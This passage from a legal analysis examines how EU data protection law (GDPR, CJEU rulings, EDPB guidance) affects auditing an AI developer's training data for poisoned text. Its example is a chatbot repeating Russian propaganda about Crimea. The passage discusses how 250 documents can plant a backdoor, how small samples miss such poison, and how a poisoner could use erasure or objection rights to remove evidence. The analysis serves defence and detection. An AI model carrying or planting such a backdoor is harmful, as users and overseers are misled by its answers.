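Digi argued that the copy had the same purpose as the original data because it guaranteed access to subscribers' data until the company had corrected the errors. The authority replied that testing was a separate purpose. The CJEU followed the Budapest court's description of the copy's purpose as testing and error correction, and compared this with the original purpose of concluding and carrying out subscription contracts. It required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two.

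The Court found such a link, since errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers had signed up for. Customers could also legitimately expect this kind of testing. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the testing itself had hurt anyone or that safeguards were missing, although the Court left the Budapest court to verify this. Purpose limitation therefore did not rule out the copy.

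Keeping the copy was still unlawful. A controller must comply with every principle in Article 5, and storage limitation required Digi to delete the data when it no longer needed them for the tests. Digi had kept them for nearly 18 months and said this was an oversight, but the Court considered that irrelevant.

Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court held the testing compatible but the storage unlawful, and that the authority reduced the fine to 80 million forints in 2023. In setting the amount, the authority considered the lack of adequate encryption and a vulnerability that had been known for nine years. According to Halász, the court also thought that satisfying just one of the factors in Article 6(4) might be enough. An auditor would be unwise to rely on that, because the Court of Justice told controllers to take all five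 factors into account.

The judgment is probably the best authority a developer has for an internal audit. Like Digi, the developer would copy data it already holds to find a fault that damages what it collected the data for. The judgment also means that the developer should delete the audit copy once it has found the poisoned data or stopped looking, even if the retention rules let it keep the original training set longer.

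The analogy has limits. Digi's customers had a contract with the company and stood to gain from the repair, whereas most people whose posts end up in a web crawl have never dealt with the developer. Digi wasn't trying to learn anything about its customers, while an auditor may want to know which posts came from the same person. The Court also did not have to consider what happens when a company gives the copy to an outsider.

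### Applying the five factors

Suppose the developer of the chatbot with the Crimea problem wants to search a training set from 2024 for the text responsible. There seems to be no published ruling on such a search, so the developer would have to apply Article 6(4) itself.

The purpose of an audit is closely linked to the purpose of training if the developer wants to find out why training went wrong and repair the model. The link is weaker if the developer wants evidence for a lawsuit, and weaker still if it wants to publish a study of Russian propaganda.

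To assess context, the developer has to consider its relationship with the people concerned and what they could reasonably expect. Someone who knows that a company trained a model on their forum posts is unlikely to be surprised that the company checks the posts for spam and manipulation, but would have reason to be surprised if it compiled a list of everyone who thinks Crimea is Russian.

The nature of the data counts against this audit, because a search for texts about Crimea is almost certain to pick out political opinions. The developer would also need an exception under Article 9 for any special-category data, even if the audit is compatible with the original purpose. A search for a meaningless trigger phrase would be easier to justify, because the phrase doesn't reveal anyone's politics.

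The consequences depend mostly on what the developer does with the results. If it only removes the matching texts from the next training set, their authors will probably never notice. If it bans accounts or reports people to the police, a false match could do real harm, for example to someone whose article quotes propaganda to refute it.

Safeguards are the factor the developer controls most, and Article 6(4) mentions encryption and pseudonymisation. For example, the developer could replace user names with codes before the search. An auditor could then see that a single account wrote 300 of the suspicious posts without learning whose account it was. The developer could also restrict the auditor to the matching passages and record every query.

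With such safeguards, searching for suspicious text is probably compatible with the purpose of training, but ranking authors by their politics probably isn't, even if the developer encrypts the ranking.

### Web pages and user conversations

With scraped data, the relevant purpose is the one for which the developer collected or obtained the text, usually training. A person's reasons for posting a comment do not become the developer's purpose, but they do affect what that person can expect. The EDPB lists several factors that shape expectations, including whether the data were public, the source's privacy settings, and whether people know that their data are online.

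With conversations, the developer deals directly with users, who could have read its privacy notice. If the notice mentions checks for manipulation, the audit may fall within the original purpose. If it mentions only providing the service and training models, the developer must argue that the audit is compatible with those purposes. Reusing conversations is harder to defend because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages and don't expect an auditor to read what they wrote. The EDPB's draft on scraping offers little help because it excludes data from a company's own users, but it does caution that informing people is not enough by itself to make them expect a use.

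The GDPR also generally requires a controller to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. If the controller didn't collect the data from the people themselves, Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception where informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the controller can publish a general notice instead. The EDPB gives the example of a developer that has forum posts going back 20 years and no practical way to contact the people who wrote them. In a contrasting example, a developer that scrapes data from a closed group of 5,000 people and has their names and email addresses must inform each of them.

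Article 13, which covers data collected directly from users, has no such exception for effort. A developer that starts auditing its users' chats for a new purpose would therefore have to tell them, which could alert the poisoner, who may be one of them. This is another reason to include audits in the privacy notice from the start.

### When an audit counts as research

Under Article 5(1)(b), reusing data for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose, provided that the controller adopts the safeguards required by Article 89(1). These include pseudonymising the data if the research can still succeed with pseudonymised data. The controller then doesn't have to apply the five compatibility factors, and neither does a developer that gives data to a university for the university's own research.

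Both still need a legal basis and, for special-category data, an Article 9 exception. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a controller can often keep its existing legal basis, but this may not work if that basis was consent. For example, a user who agreed to training on their chats has not necessarily agreed to having those chats used in a study of propaganda.

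Showing that an audit is research is harder. The draft guidelines list six factors, and a project that meets all of them can be presumed to be scientific research. If it misses some, the controller has to justify treating it as research, which becomes easier the more factors it meets. The table applies the factors to three typical audits.

| Factor | University study | Company's internal investigation | Commissioned audit |
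|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Yes, with a research plan | Possible, but often improvised after an incident | Usually, under the firm's own procedures |
| Ethical standards | Yes, if an ethics board reviews the plan | Possible, but needs a review that few incidents allow time for | Professional rules, perhaps without ethical review |
| Verifiable and shared results | Yes, if the developer can't block publication | Unlikely if the findings stay confidential | Depends on whether the client must publish |
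| Autonomy and independence | Yes, if the team chooses its questions and methods | Weak, since managers set the task | Weak if the client sets the questions |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Yes | Mainly to repair the product | Mainly to answer the client |
| Potential to contribute to scientific knowledge | Yes, with a new method or finding | Possible | Possible |

The university study has the best chance of being allowed to reuse the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up and a university investigate bias in generative models, with outside funding, ethical review and a peer-reviewed paper. A study of poisoning could be set up the same way. Its case would be weaker if the developer supplied the data on condition that it could choose the questions or veto the paper, although the draft allows limits on sharing to protect trade secrets.

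A company's investigation can count as research even if the company wants to make money from it. The draft recognises commercial research, and researchers at a company can be as qualified as those at a university. But an investigation that ends in a confidential memo resembles the EDPB's example of a retailer analysing its sales data for marketing, which is not research. The company would then have to rely on the five factors and the Digi judgment, where its wish to repair its own product helps it.

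The independence of a commissioned audit depends more on the contract than on the auditor's qualifications. If the client sets the questions and owns the report, the work isn't independent, even if professors carry it out. The audit may still be lawful as the client's own processing, with the audit firm as its processor, but the client has to show that the purpose is compatible. If the contract let the auditors choose the methods and decide whether to publish, the audit would be much closer to the university study.

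These factors may still change. The consultation the EDPB (2026) announced in April closed on 25 June, and no final version had appeared by early December. The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to EU digital law, would also give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research, as Wyber explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026).

### Consent or a law

If an audit is neither compatible with the data's original purpose nor research, the developer can ask for consent. This is impractical for scraped data, because the developer can't identify and contact everyone in a web crawl. Publishing something online is not consent to scraping, as the EDPB points out, and neither is the absence of a robots.txt file, which websites use to tell crawlers to stay away. With conversations, the developer can ask its users, but the people behind a campaign would presumably refuse,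 and the audit would then leave out their conversations.

The alternative is an EU or national law that permits the new use. Article 6(4) requires such a law to be necessary and proportionate for one of the objectives in Article 23(1), which include national security and the prosecution of crime. A developer's wish to fight disinformation doesn't qualify. The EDPB notes that the AI Act has specific rules on using special-category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk AI systems, but searching a chatbot's training data for a propagandist's articles is a different task.

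## Do data minimisation and deletion duties remove the evidence an audit needs?

Data minimisation and deletion duties can remove the evidence an audit needs. A developer may be free to search its old training data for the Crimea text and still find nothing, because it deleted the text, the author's name or the whole dataset once training ended. The GDPR requires the developer to have a reason for keeping any personal data, but seldom sets a date for deletion. A developer can usually justify keeping a list of websites for much longer than the names of the people who posted on them.

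### Necessary for what?

Data minimisation limits what a developer may keep, but it also requires the data to be adequate for its purpose. An auditor who kept suspicious posts but deleted their dates might be unable to tell a campaign from a coincidence, and could accuse innocent people on poor evidence. In that case, minimisation is a reason to keep the dates. But it doesn't require anyone to carry out an audit, so a developer with no plans for one can't use adequacy to justify keeping more data.

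Whether data are necessary depends on the purpose. If a developer collected web pages only to train a model, it has less reason to keep them once training ends. If it also stated from the start that it would investigate manipulation for as long as the model was in use, it needs at least some of the pages until it withdraws the model. A developer that first thinks of an audit two years later may already have had a duty to delete them. The audit might still be compatible with the original purpose, but that would not excuse the late deletion. The court took the same approach to Digi's test database.

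Stating the purpose early doesn't justify keeping everything, because the developer also has to consider whether something less intrusive would work as well. CIPL (2025), an industry-funded think tank, describes how the French regulator, the CNIL, refused a pharmaceutical company's request to process the records of every active patient at the medical centres in a research project, although most of them did not have prostate cancer. Keeping 3 billion pages to find 250 poisoned ones might seem similar, except that a medical centre can presumably pick out the relevant patients by their diagnosis, while a developer can't pick out the poisoned pages until it knows what the poison looks like.

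The CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) gives the most direct official guidance on keeping training data for audits. Developers should in principle delete data that they no longer need for day-to-day development. However, the CNIL accepts that stored training data can make audits possible, and that this may justify keeping it longer if documentation or statistics about the dataset would not achieve a similar result. The developer must then keep only what it needs, separate it from the data in everyday use and protect it with stronger security. If the risk to people is small, it can keep the data for a few months to several years, but it can't extend that period indefinitely by starting a new round of development each time the period ends.

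The CNIL had in mind systems whose failure could seriously affect people, and it mentions measuring bias but not tracing propaganda. A developer with the Crimea problem would therefore have to argue that its case is comparable. The developer could add that the CNIL lists malicious poisoning as one reason to monitor a dataset, at least for models that keep learning, and suggests regularly comparing the data, or a sample, with the sources.

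### What developers would delete under the EDPB's draft

The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping list many ways to reduce personal data. How much these hurt an audit depends largely on whether the developer applies them before or after training. If the developer excludes a page before training, the auditor loses little, because the page can't have influenced the model. But the EDPB notes that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, so deleting a page after training may leave in place any slant the page introduced and remove the evidence of where it came from.

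Some data minimisation measures remove clues before training, from pages that the model still learns from. The EDPB recommends filters that recognise personal data by their format, such as telephone numbers. But press releases often carry a contact number, and the same number on dozens of unrelated sites would suggest a single sender.

The EDPB also suggests replacing names with placeholders. An auditor can still group posts by author if each person has a separate placeholder, but not if everyone has the same one.

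Synthetic text would be even harder to trace. The EDPB wants developers to replace some or all real data with synthetic data where feasible. Suppose a developer has a model rewrite forum posts to remove personal details. The rewritten Crimea post may make the same argument in different words, so a search for matching phrases won't find the original. The experiments with dolphin-loving teacher models suggest that the rewriting model could also add a preference of its own.

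Removing duplicates, which the EDPB lists as a way to stop models from memorising personal data, also removes evidence, because a text that appeared on hundreds of sites then looks like an ordinary post. The developer could keep most of this evidence with little effort by recording how many copies it removed, which sites they came from and their dates.

Much of this deletion will happen before anyone has looked at the data. *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, advises developers to build minimisation into the scraping system. A program would then select what to discard, and an auditor would need at least the program's settings to know what is missing.

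### What the draft would preserve

Developers who followed the same draft would also create records that an auditor could use. Before scraping, they should define precise collection criteria and draw up an inventory of the data. The EDPB also suggests that they publish an updated list of the websites they scrape. If a complete list would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, they should make the list as complete as they can and explain which types of source they left out and why. Developers who obtain a ready-made dataset should say how to contact the organisation that supplied it, which would let an auditor trace the data back one step.

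Privacy World, a blog connected to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticises the draft for measuring compliance more by the developer's paperwork than by any real reduction in intrusion. It argues that developers can't know everything they have collected or undo what a model has learned, so in practice they will document their criteria, exclusions, filters and responses to requests. That may be a fair complaint on behalf of the people in the data, but these documents would be very useful to an auditor because they describe the stages at which poisoned data could have entered or been removed.

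None of these records shows who wrote a page, and Article 11 of the GDPR makes it easier for developers to discard names. A controller whose purpose doesn't require identifying people need not keep or obtain identifying information solely to comply with the GDPR. An auditor therefore can't argue that the developer had to keep user names in case somebody asked for a copy of their data. Article 11 doesn't forbid keeping the names for another purpose, such as an audit, but the developer would have to show that the audit needs them.

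Several of the most useful measures are only recommendations or good practice, and the draft is not final. The EDPB's consultation closed on 30 October. According to a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the text will probably undergo small changes but no major redesign.

### How much a random sample can show

A developer might hope to satisfy both the regulator and the auditor by keeping a small random sample of its training data and deleting the rest. If it keeps a share *s* of the documents, and *n* of the original documents were poisoned, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

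$$P = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

The table applies this to the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

| Share of documents kept | Poisoned documents expected in the sample | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 92% | 46% |
| 10% | 25 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The 92% for a 1% sample is the chance that the sample contains a poisoned document, not that anyone finds one. The sample from a training set of 3 billion documents would hold 30 million, two or three of them poisoned. An auditor who knows the trigger phrase could find these with a simple search, but would otherwise have to notice a couple of odd pages among 30 million.

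Finding no poisoned documents in a small sample of the training data is weak evidence that the full dataset contains none, even if the auditor knows exactly what to look for. With a 1% sample, that result rules out only attacks of about 300 or more documents at the usual 95% confidence level, so an attack with 250 could go undetected. With a 0.1% sample, the threshold is about 3,000.

A sample also can't show the extent of a campaign. Two or three similar posts may be a coincidence, and the developer has deleted the other 247 or so that could have shown whether they were. The auditor can't count the accounts involved or see which site published the text first. But a single poisoned document gives the auditor phrases to search for in Common Crawl, where more of the campaign may survive.

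Samples detect large campaigns much better than small ones. A 0.1% sample of Common Crawl would contain about 40 of the roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda articles archived by late 2025. A year earlier, when the archive held 37, a sample of the same proportion would have had less than a 4% chance of containing one. A small sample can therefore help a developer estimate how much state media it has collected, but it is a poor way to look for a backdoor.

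These figures assume that the developer samples individual documents. If it keeps 1% of websites instead, and the attacker put all 250 documents on one site, the sample has a 99% chance of containing none of them.

### Could a poisoner have the evidence erased?

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a controller erase their personal data in certain situations, such as when the controller no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep processing them after the person objects. Suppose the person who posted the Crimea comments asks the developer to delete them all.

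An erasure request would carry some risk for the poster. Only individuals have the right to erasure, so the agency that ordered the comments can't make the request itself. If the developer can show that it can't identify the people in its data, Article 11 means it doesn't have to act on an erasure request unless the person supplies information that identifies them. That information would give the developer the link between an account and a real person, which is usually the hardest thing for an investigator to find. If the account used an invented name, the poster would also have to admit that.

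The developer may also be able to refuse erasure. Article 17(3) exempts data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A developer could rely on this exception if it were preparing to sue the poster or defending itself against a customer who suffered losses from a poisoned model. The mere possibility that the data might be useful in court someday is probably not enough. Another exception covers scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, which could help a university studying the campaign.

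A poisoner's erasure request is much more likely to succeed before anyone suspects an attack. The developer then has no claim to defend and no investigation to protect, and the request looks like any other. The EDPB's draft encourages developers to offer an opt-out list where people can name their accounts on particular sites, including before the developer collects the data. A poisoner who used the list before collection would defeat the attack, because the posts would never reach the model. But a request made after training could remove the posts from the dataset and leave their effect on the model. A few hundred such requests about similar posts would attract attention, but a handful probably wouldn't.

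The poster could also delete the comments from the newspaper's website. That would remove the copy an outsider is most likely to check, but not the developer's copy or the one in Common Crawl.

The people a campaign attacks may also get evidence deleted without meaning to. If one of the poisoned articles falsely accuses a Ukrainian official of a crime, the official has reason to demand that the developer erase it.

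### Restriction as a way to freeze evidence

The official could instead ask for restriction under Article 18. The developer would then keep the article but could otherwise use it only with the official's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important reasons of public interest. This would keep the article out of the next training run.

A guide by the law firm Bird & Bird lists the four situations in which people can demand restriction:

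- They dispute the accuracy of the data, and the controller needs time to check.
- They have objected to processing that relies on legitimate interests, and the controller is considering whether its reasons outweigh theirs.
- The processing is unlawful, but they prefer restriction to erasure.
- The controller no longer needs the data, but they need them for a legal claim.

The official could probably use at least the first of these, and the last if they plan to sue.

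Restriction has serious gaps as a way to preserve evidence. Only the people in the data can demand it, so an auditor can't use Article 18 to stop a developer from deleting a dataset. It covers only data about the person who asks, so it might protect the article about the official but not the other 249. If the person disputes the data's accuracy, the restriction may end once the developer has checked the facts. A poisoner could also use Article 18 to slow an audit by objecting to the use of their posts and demanding restriction while the developer considers the objection. The developer would then have to show that its audit served a legal claim, other people's rights or an important public interest.

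A developer can do something similar on its own initiative. When it first suspects poisoning, it can pause scheduled deletion of the documents concerned, move them to a separate store and let only the investigators open them. Since no one has exercised a right under Article 18, the developer needs its own legal basis and a reason for keeping each type of data. It should decide in advance when the pause will end. Unless a court orders preservation, the choice is largely the developer's, and a company that fears what an audit might find has little reason to pause deletion.

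### What to keep instead of everything

A developer that can't justify keeping the full dataset could still keep smaller records, such as the documents someone has already flagged as suspicious, a source manifest (a list of domains, page addresses and collection dates), and a hash of each document (a short code computed from its text).

| What the developer keeps | Tracing it still permits | Main gap |
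|---|---|---|
| Full copy with source records | Content, domain and time, as well as accounts if the user names survive; estimates of each document's influence | Rarely identifies the person behind an account, and exposes the most people if it leaks |
| Suspicious subset with source records | The same, but only for the flagged documents | Misses poison that nobody suspected, and offers no ordinary documents for comparison |
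| Hashes of all documents | Confirms that an exact copy found elsewhere was in the dataset | Can't restore a deleted text or recognise an edited one |
| Source manifest | Domain and time | Doesn't show what a page contained, or usually who wrote it |

An auditor can't recover a deleted text from its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte code whether the input is a headline or a novel, so hashes for 3 billion documents would fit into about 96 gigabytes. To use them, the auditor has to find a copy of the suspected text elsewhere, hash it and look for the same code in the developer's list. If the copy differs from the deleted text by even a comma, the codes won't match.

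Hashes and a manifest are much more useful together. Suppose the manifest shows that the developer collected the newspaper's football report, with the Crimea comment below it, in March 2024. The auditor finds a copy from the same week in Common Crawl, and its hash matches the one the developer kept. This confirms that the developer had that exact text, which it has since deleted. The method fails if Common Crawl never captured the comment or the page changed between the two visits. It can also fail if the auditor's software extracts the text slightly differently, so the developer should keep the extraction program too.

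A developer that stores hashes may still be subject to the GDPR. In its final guidelines on blockchain, adopted in July, the EDPB (2026) treats a hash of personal data as personal data, even though the original is hard to recover from it. Someone who suspects that an email address is in a list can hash the address and look for a match. The EDPB considers ordinary hashes generally too weak for personal data on a public blockchain and describes hashes that also depend on a secret key. Only people who have both the original text and the key can check those hashes for a match. If the developer deletes the key, the hash should no longer be linkable to the text, which protects the author but prevents the auditor from using the hash. A cryptographic commitment, a related technique, has the same drawback.

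Whether a hash is personal data can also depend on who holds it. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A university that works independently and receives keyed hashes without the key might therefore hold anonymous data, but it couldn't check any texts against them. An audit firm that works on the developer's instructions can't rely on this distinction, because the EDPB assesses a processor's data from the controller's point of view. The law firm Slaughter and May regrets that the blockchain guidelines do not give more detail on when hashing makes data anonymous. Until the EDPB clarifies this, a cautious developer would treat hashes of personal data as personal data.

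A manifest usually contains less personal data, but may still contain some. The address of a profile page may include a user name, and a personal blog's domain may be its owner's name. The CNIL warns that the date or place of collection can help re-identify people, and applies minimisation to these records too. A developer could shorten such addresses to the domain when it doesn't expect to need the exact page, but for a large forum this would leave the auditor with little more than the forum's name.

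### How flexible should minimisation be?

Each of these smaller options requires the developer to guess what an auditor will want. CIPL argues that developers often can't guess this, because they discover which data matter only as they test and refine a model. Data that seem unnecessary at first may turn out to be essential for security or for correcting bias, and strict deletion could prevent a developer from fixing a harmful model. CIPL therefore wants regulators to apply minimisation and storage limitation flexibly. It cites the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, which hold that processing large datasets to reduce harmful bias doesn't breach minimisation.

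CIPL has an interest in the outcome, since more than 85 member companies help fund it. Its examples of old data that became valuable are traffic data and patient records, not poisoned training sets. But the argument may fit poisoning better than it fits those examples, because attackers design poisoned data to be hard to recognise when the developer collects it.

The usual objection to keeping data in case an audit needs them is that a company could use the same argument to keep everything, since almost anything might prove useful one day. Each extra year of storage also gives hackers another chance to steal the data. CIPL's own survey of regulators includes the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which rejects processing more data just because they might be useful later. The CNIL likewise insists on a real need and a limited period.

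Privacy campaigners have made a broader version of this complaint about the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position. In *AI* (2026), noyb, a group that brings privacy complaints against companies, accuses the member states of creating "massive loopholes for AI". White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants to make AI training easier but keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

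The two sides are closer on audits than their language suggests. CIPL accepts that developers should document why they need each category of data, set proportionate retention periods and review them regularly. A developer could follow that advice and satisfy much of the CNIL's guidance by keeping the full text for a fixed period after release, when users are likely to report strange behaviour, and then keeping only a manifest, hashes and any documents under investigation. Choosing the period is the hard part, because someone may first trigger a backdoor long after any deletion date the developer could reasonably defend.

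## Can an audit rest on legitimate interest or another legal basis?

A company that audits its own training data will usually have to rely on legitimate interest, since it can't get everyone's consent and no EU law clearly requires the audit. Legitimate interest probably covers a search for suspicious text. It is a weaker basis for collecting everything one account has posted, and the company would need good evidence against that account first.

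### The three-step test

The EDPB's guidelines on legitimate interests and its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models set out the same three-part test. The controller or someone else must have a legitimate interest in the processing, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it. The controller should work through the test before processing the data and write down its reasoning. The EDPB warns controllers against treating legitimate interest as a last resort, but also against choosing it automatically because it looks less demanding than the other legal bases.

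The EDPB considers an interest legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real and present rather than speculative. "Improving our models" is lawful but vague. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, given how much data Meta was processing. "Finding out whether a comment campaign caused our model's answers about Crimea" is much more precise. The interest is also present if the developer has seen the answers and confirmed that they don't come from live search.

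The EDPB's opinion gives three examples of possible legitimate interests in AI: developing a chatbot to assist users, developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving threat detection in an information system. A search for a backdoor is close to threat detection. A search for comments from fake accounts partly resembles fraud detection, although the EDPB was describing the development of an AI detector, not an investigation of what an AI model learned. A search for articles that a state broadcaster published under its own name resembles neither threat detection nor fraud detection, but it could still qualify, because the list is only illustrative and a developer can have a lawful interest in knowing why its product favours one government.

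To pass the necessity step, the processing must be able to achieve its purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. It is unclear how good the alternative has to be. The EDPB's draft on web scraping considers only alternatives that are equally effective. But its opinion quotes an adviser to the CJEU, Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who thought that an alternative need only "perform adequately", even if it was less convenient. On that view, an auditor who wants a full copy of a dataset because it is faster to work with would fail the necessity step if a restricted search tool were adequate.

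In the balancing step, the controller considers how sensitive the data are, how it will use them, what could happen to the people concerned and what those people could reasonably expect. Recital 47 of the GDPR ties those expectations to the time and context of collection. Benefits to the people in the data count in the audit's favour. The EDPB's (2024) summary of the guidelines lists freedom of expression and freedom of thought among the rights that can weigh against the controller, and both matter when an auditor is looking for political texts.

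### Is a poisoned model a security problem?

Two GDPR recitals name interests that can help an auditor with the first step. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the GDPR's articles.

Recital 47 recognises a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud. In its 2024 draft guidelines, the EDPB asked controllers to specify the type of fraud and the data they need to prevent it, according to a summary in the National Law Review. An auditor would struggle to do this for most propaganda. For example, three hundred comments from invented readers are deceptive, but it is hard to identify a victim or a loss.

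Recital 49, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, covers processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security. It defines that security as a system's ability to resist accidents and unlawful or malicious actions that compromise stored or transmitted personal data, or the security of related services. Its examples include stopping attacks that overload a service and preventing the spread of malicious code.

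The reference to related services makes this broader than the GDPR's security duties, which protect only personal data. A chatbot is a service, and a backdoor that makes it run an attacker's program is a security failure by any ordinary definition. A pro-Russian slant is harder to classify as one, because the service works as designed and publishing a one-sided article is usually legal. Network security therefore covers a model's integrity when poisoning lets someone make the model act in ways its operator has not authorised, but probably not when poisoning only changes the slant of its answers. A genuine security interest satisfies only the first step of the legitimate interest test, and A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest* notes that the processing must still pass the necessity and balancing steps.

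*Breyer*, the case that treated visitors' internet addresses as personal data, also concerned whether a website could keep them for security. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing his address after his visits. The government wanted the addresses to fend off attacks and prosecute the attackers. German law, as usually read, let a website keep such data after a visit only for billing. The CJEU ruled in 2016 that national law could not exclude every other reason in advance, because a website's operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping its services running.

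The ruling left open whether the balancing favored the government. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice sent it back to a lower court in 2017 to determine how serious the threat of attack was. The government had chosen not to store addresses on many of its sites because they attracted few attacks.

*Breyer* supports a developer that wants to keep source records before it suspects anyone, because the government in that case was preparing for attacks that had not yet happened. But the German court's reaction suggests that the developer should have evidence of the danger to its own model. Published experiments with 250 poisoned documents are some evidence, and signs of a campaign aimed at the developer's sources would be stronger evidence. The analogy is weaker for propaganda, because the government was trying to keep its websites online, while the developer is protecting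 the content of its model's answers.

### Searching by text, then by account

Suppose the chatbot still gives the Russian government's answer about Crimea when the developer switches off live search. Journalists have published phrases from a campaign that posts comments on regional newspapers' websites, and the developer wants to know whether the campaign's comments are in its 2024 crawl.

The developer starts by searching for the phrases. Its interest is in finding and removing the cause of a known fault. It can also count its users' interest in accurate answers, because the test includes the interests of third parties.

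The search is necessary if nothing less intrusive would work. A list of domains can't show which pages carried the comments, a small sample would probably miss them, and tests of the model alone can't show which website its answers came from. But the developer can have a program search the crawl and show the auditors only the matching passages, with user names masked. Letting the auditors browse whole pages would probably fail the second step, because the narrower search works just as well.

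The balance favours this search. The commenters posted publicly, and the EDPB suggests as a rule of thumb that people who do this are more likely to expect others to process what they wrote. In one of its examples, a developer that trains a model on freely accessible text and adopts a range of safeguards would generally pass the balancing step. Searching the same text for copied phrases intrudes little further if the developer uses the results only to remove some comments from its next training set. Sorting the matches by domain adds hardly any intrusion, except where the domain belongs to a private blogger.

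Suppose the search finds 900 comments, 300 of them almost identical and posted within a week. The developer wants to know whether the same accounts posted them. If the account names are pseudonymised, the auditors might learn that 12 accounts posted 280 of the 300 without learning the accounts' names or anything else they posted. This should still pass, because it answers the question while revealing very little about anyone.

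The balance changes when the developer searches the whole crawl for those 12 names and collects every post. The developer would then be profiling people across sites where they may not have expected anyone to connect their posts. The EDPB warns in its draft on scraping that people may censor themselves if an AI model could be used to identify those who wanted to speak anonymously, and an auditor's search could have the same effect. A common nickname may also belong to different people on different sites, so the profile could mix a propagandist's posts with a stranger's.

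The developer also has a different interest now. It already knows which comments to remove, so it no longer needs the account names to repair the model. It wants to know who was responsible, perhaps to warn the newspapers or to recognise the accounts next time. That can be a legitimate interest too, but the developer has to repeat all three steps for it. One argument for the wider search is that it could clear someone, since an account that has discussed gardening for ten years is less likely to be a hired propagandist than one that has posted only about Crimea. The developer could get most of this benefit by using a program to report the account's age and range of topics, without showing anyone the posts.

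Safeguards can decide a close balancing test in the developer's favor, but the EDPB counts only those that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Good encryption and restricted access probably don't count, since the GDPR's security rules require them. The developer could set a threshold in advance, such as ten nearly identical comments, below which nobody may search for an account's name. It could also require someone outside the investigation to approve each name, exclude health forums from the search, and have a person check every match before anyone acts on it.

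Some of the measures that the EDPB recommends for training would defeat an audit. One is to prevent anyone from combining data through individual identifiers, which would stop the auditor from seeing that 12 accounts posted 280 comments. The EDPB accepts that this measure may be inappropriate if the developer has shown a reasonable need to gather different data about the same person. Another is an unconditional opt-out. If it also applied to audits, the people behind a campaign would be quick to use it.

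Necessity is harder to show for users' conversations, because the developer can ask its users for permission. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the CJEU pointed out that the association could have asked the members first. A developer that wants to give chats to an outside auditor should expect the same objection. It could reply that a propagandist would refuse. Although that is a good reason not to ask suspected propagandists, it is a poor reason to share other users' chats without asking them.

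### Telling people about the audit

A developer that relies on legitimate interest still has to tell people what it is doing with their data. For scraped text, it can sometimes rely on the Article 14 exception for disproportionate effort. The EDPB wants controllers to consider the dataset as a whole and weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not being told. Controllers should consider how many people are involved, how old the data are and which safeguards are in place. The EDPB also says they should not rely on the exception routinely unless they are working on research, statistics or archives.

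The search for phrases across the whole crawl fits the exception well, but the exception becomes harder to justify as the audit narrows. If the developer ends up with 12 accounts and has an email address for each, it can write to all of them in an afternoon.

Article 14 has another exception for cases where giving notice would make the purpose of the processing impossible to achieve or seriously impair it. EU regulators' transparency guidelines give the example of a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities without warning the customer. Under the guidelines, the controller must show that the notice alone would defeat the purpose. An auditor could argue that a propagandist who was warned would delete the comments and abandon the accounts. This argument is strong while the developer is still collecting evidence from the live websites, but weak once it has copies. The bank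 was also legally prohibited from tipping off the customer, on pain of criminal liability, while the developer is under no such prohibition.

A privacy notice that already mentions checks for manipulation reduces the problem, because it doesn't have to name the campaign under investigation. It can also explain how to object.

### What if the suspected manipulator objects?

Under Article 21, people can object to processing that relies on legitimate interest, for reasons relating to their particular situation. The developer then has to stop using their data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for legal claims. This is harder to meet than the original balancing test because the developer has to justify using one particular person's data, and a general benefit to the product may not be compelling enough.

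The person behind one of the 12 accounts could write to object without confessing to anything. They could say that they live in Crimea, hold unpopular views and fear harassment if a list of commenters leaks. An innocent commenter might write the same letter and would have an excellent reason to object.

The developer's answer should therefore depend on its evidence. If the account posted 40 nearly identical comments on 40 newspapers' sites in a week, and the model repeats them, the developer has a good case for continuing to examine those comments but a much weaker one for collecting the account's other posts. If it has only one comment containing a phrase from the journalists' list, it should stop using that person's data. The audit can continue either way, because an objection covers only the data of the person who makes it.

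Privacy law still protects people who have done wrong. In 2014, the EU's data protection regulators gave the example of a shop owner who wanted to post a suspected shoplifter's photograph and home address on the wall. The suspect's interests could still prevail over the shop owner's. By the same reasoning, a developer may be entitled to keep a propagandist's comments as evidence but not to publish the propagandist's name.

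As with an erasure request, a manipulator who objects may have to reveal who is behind the account, and the objection works best before anyone suspects a campaign.
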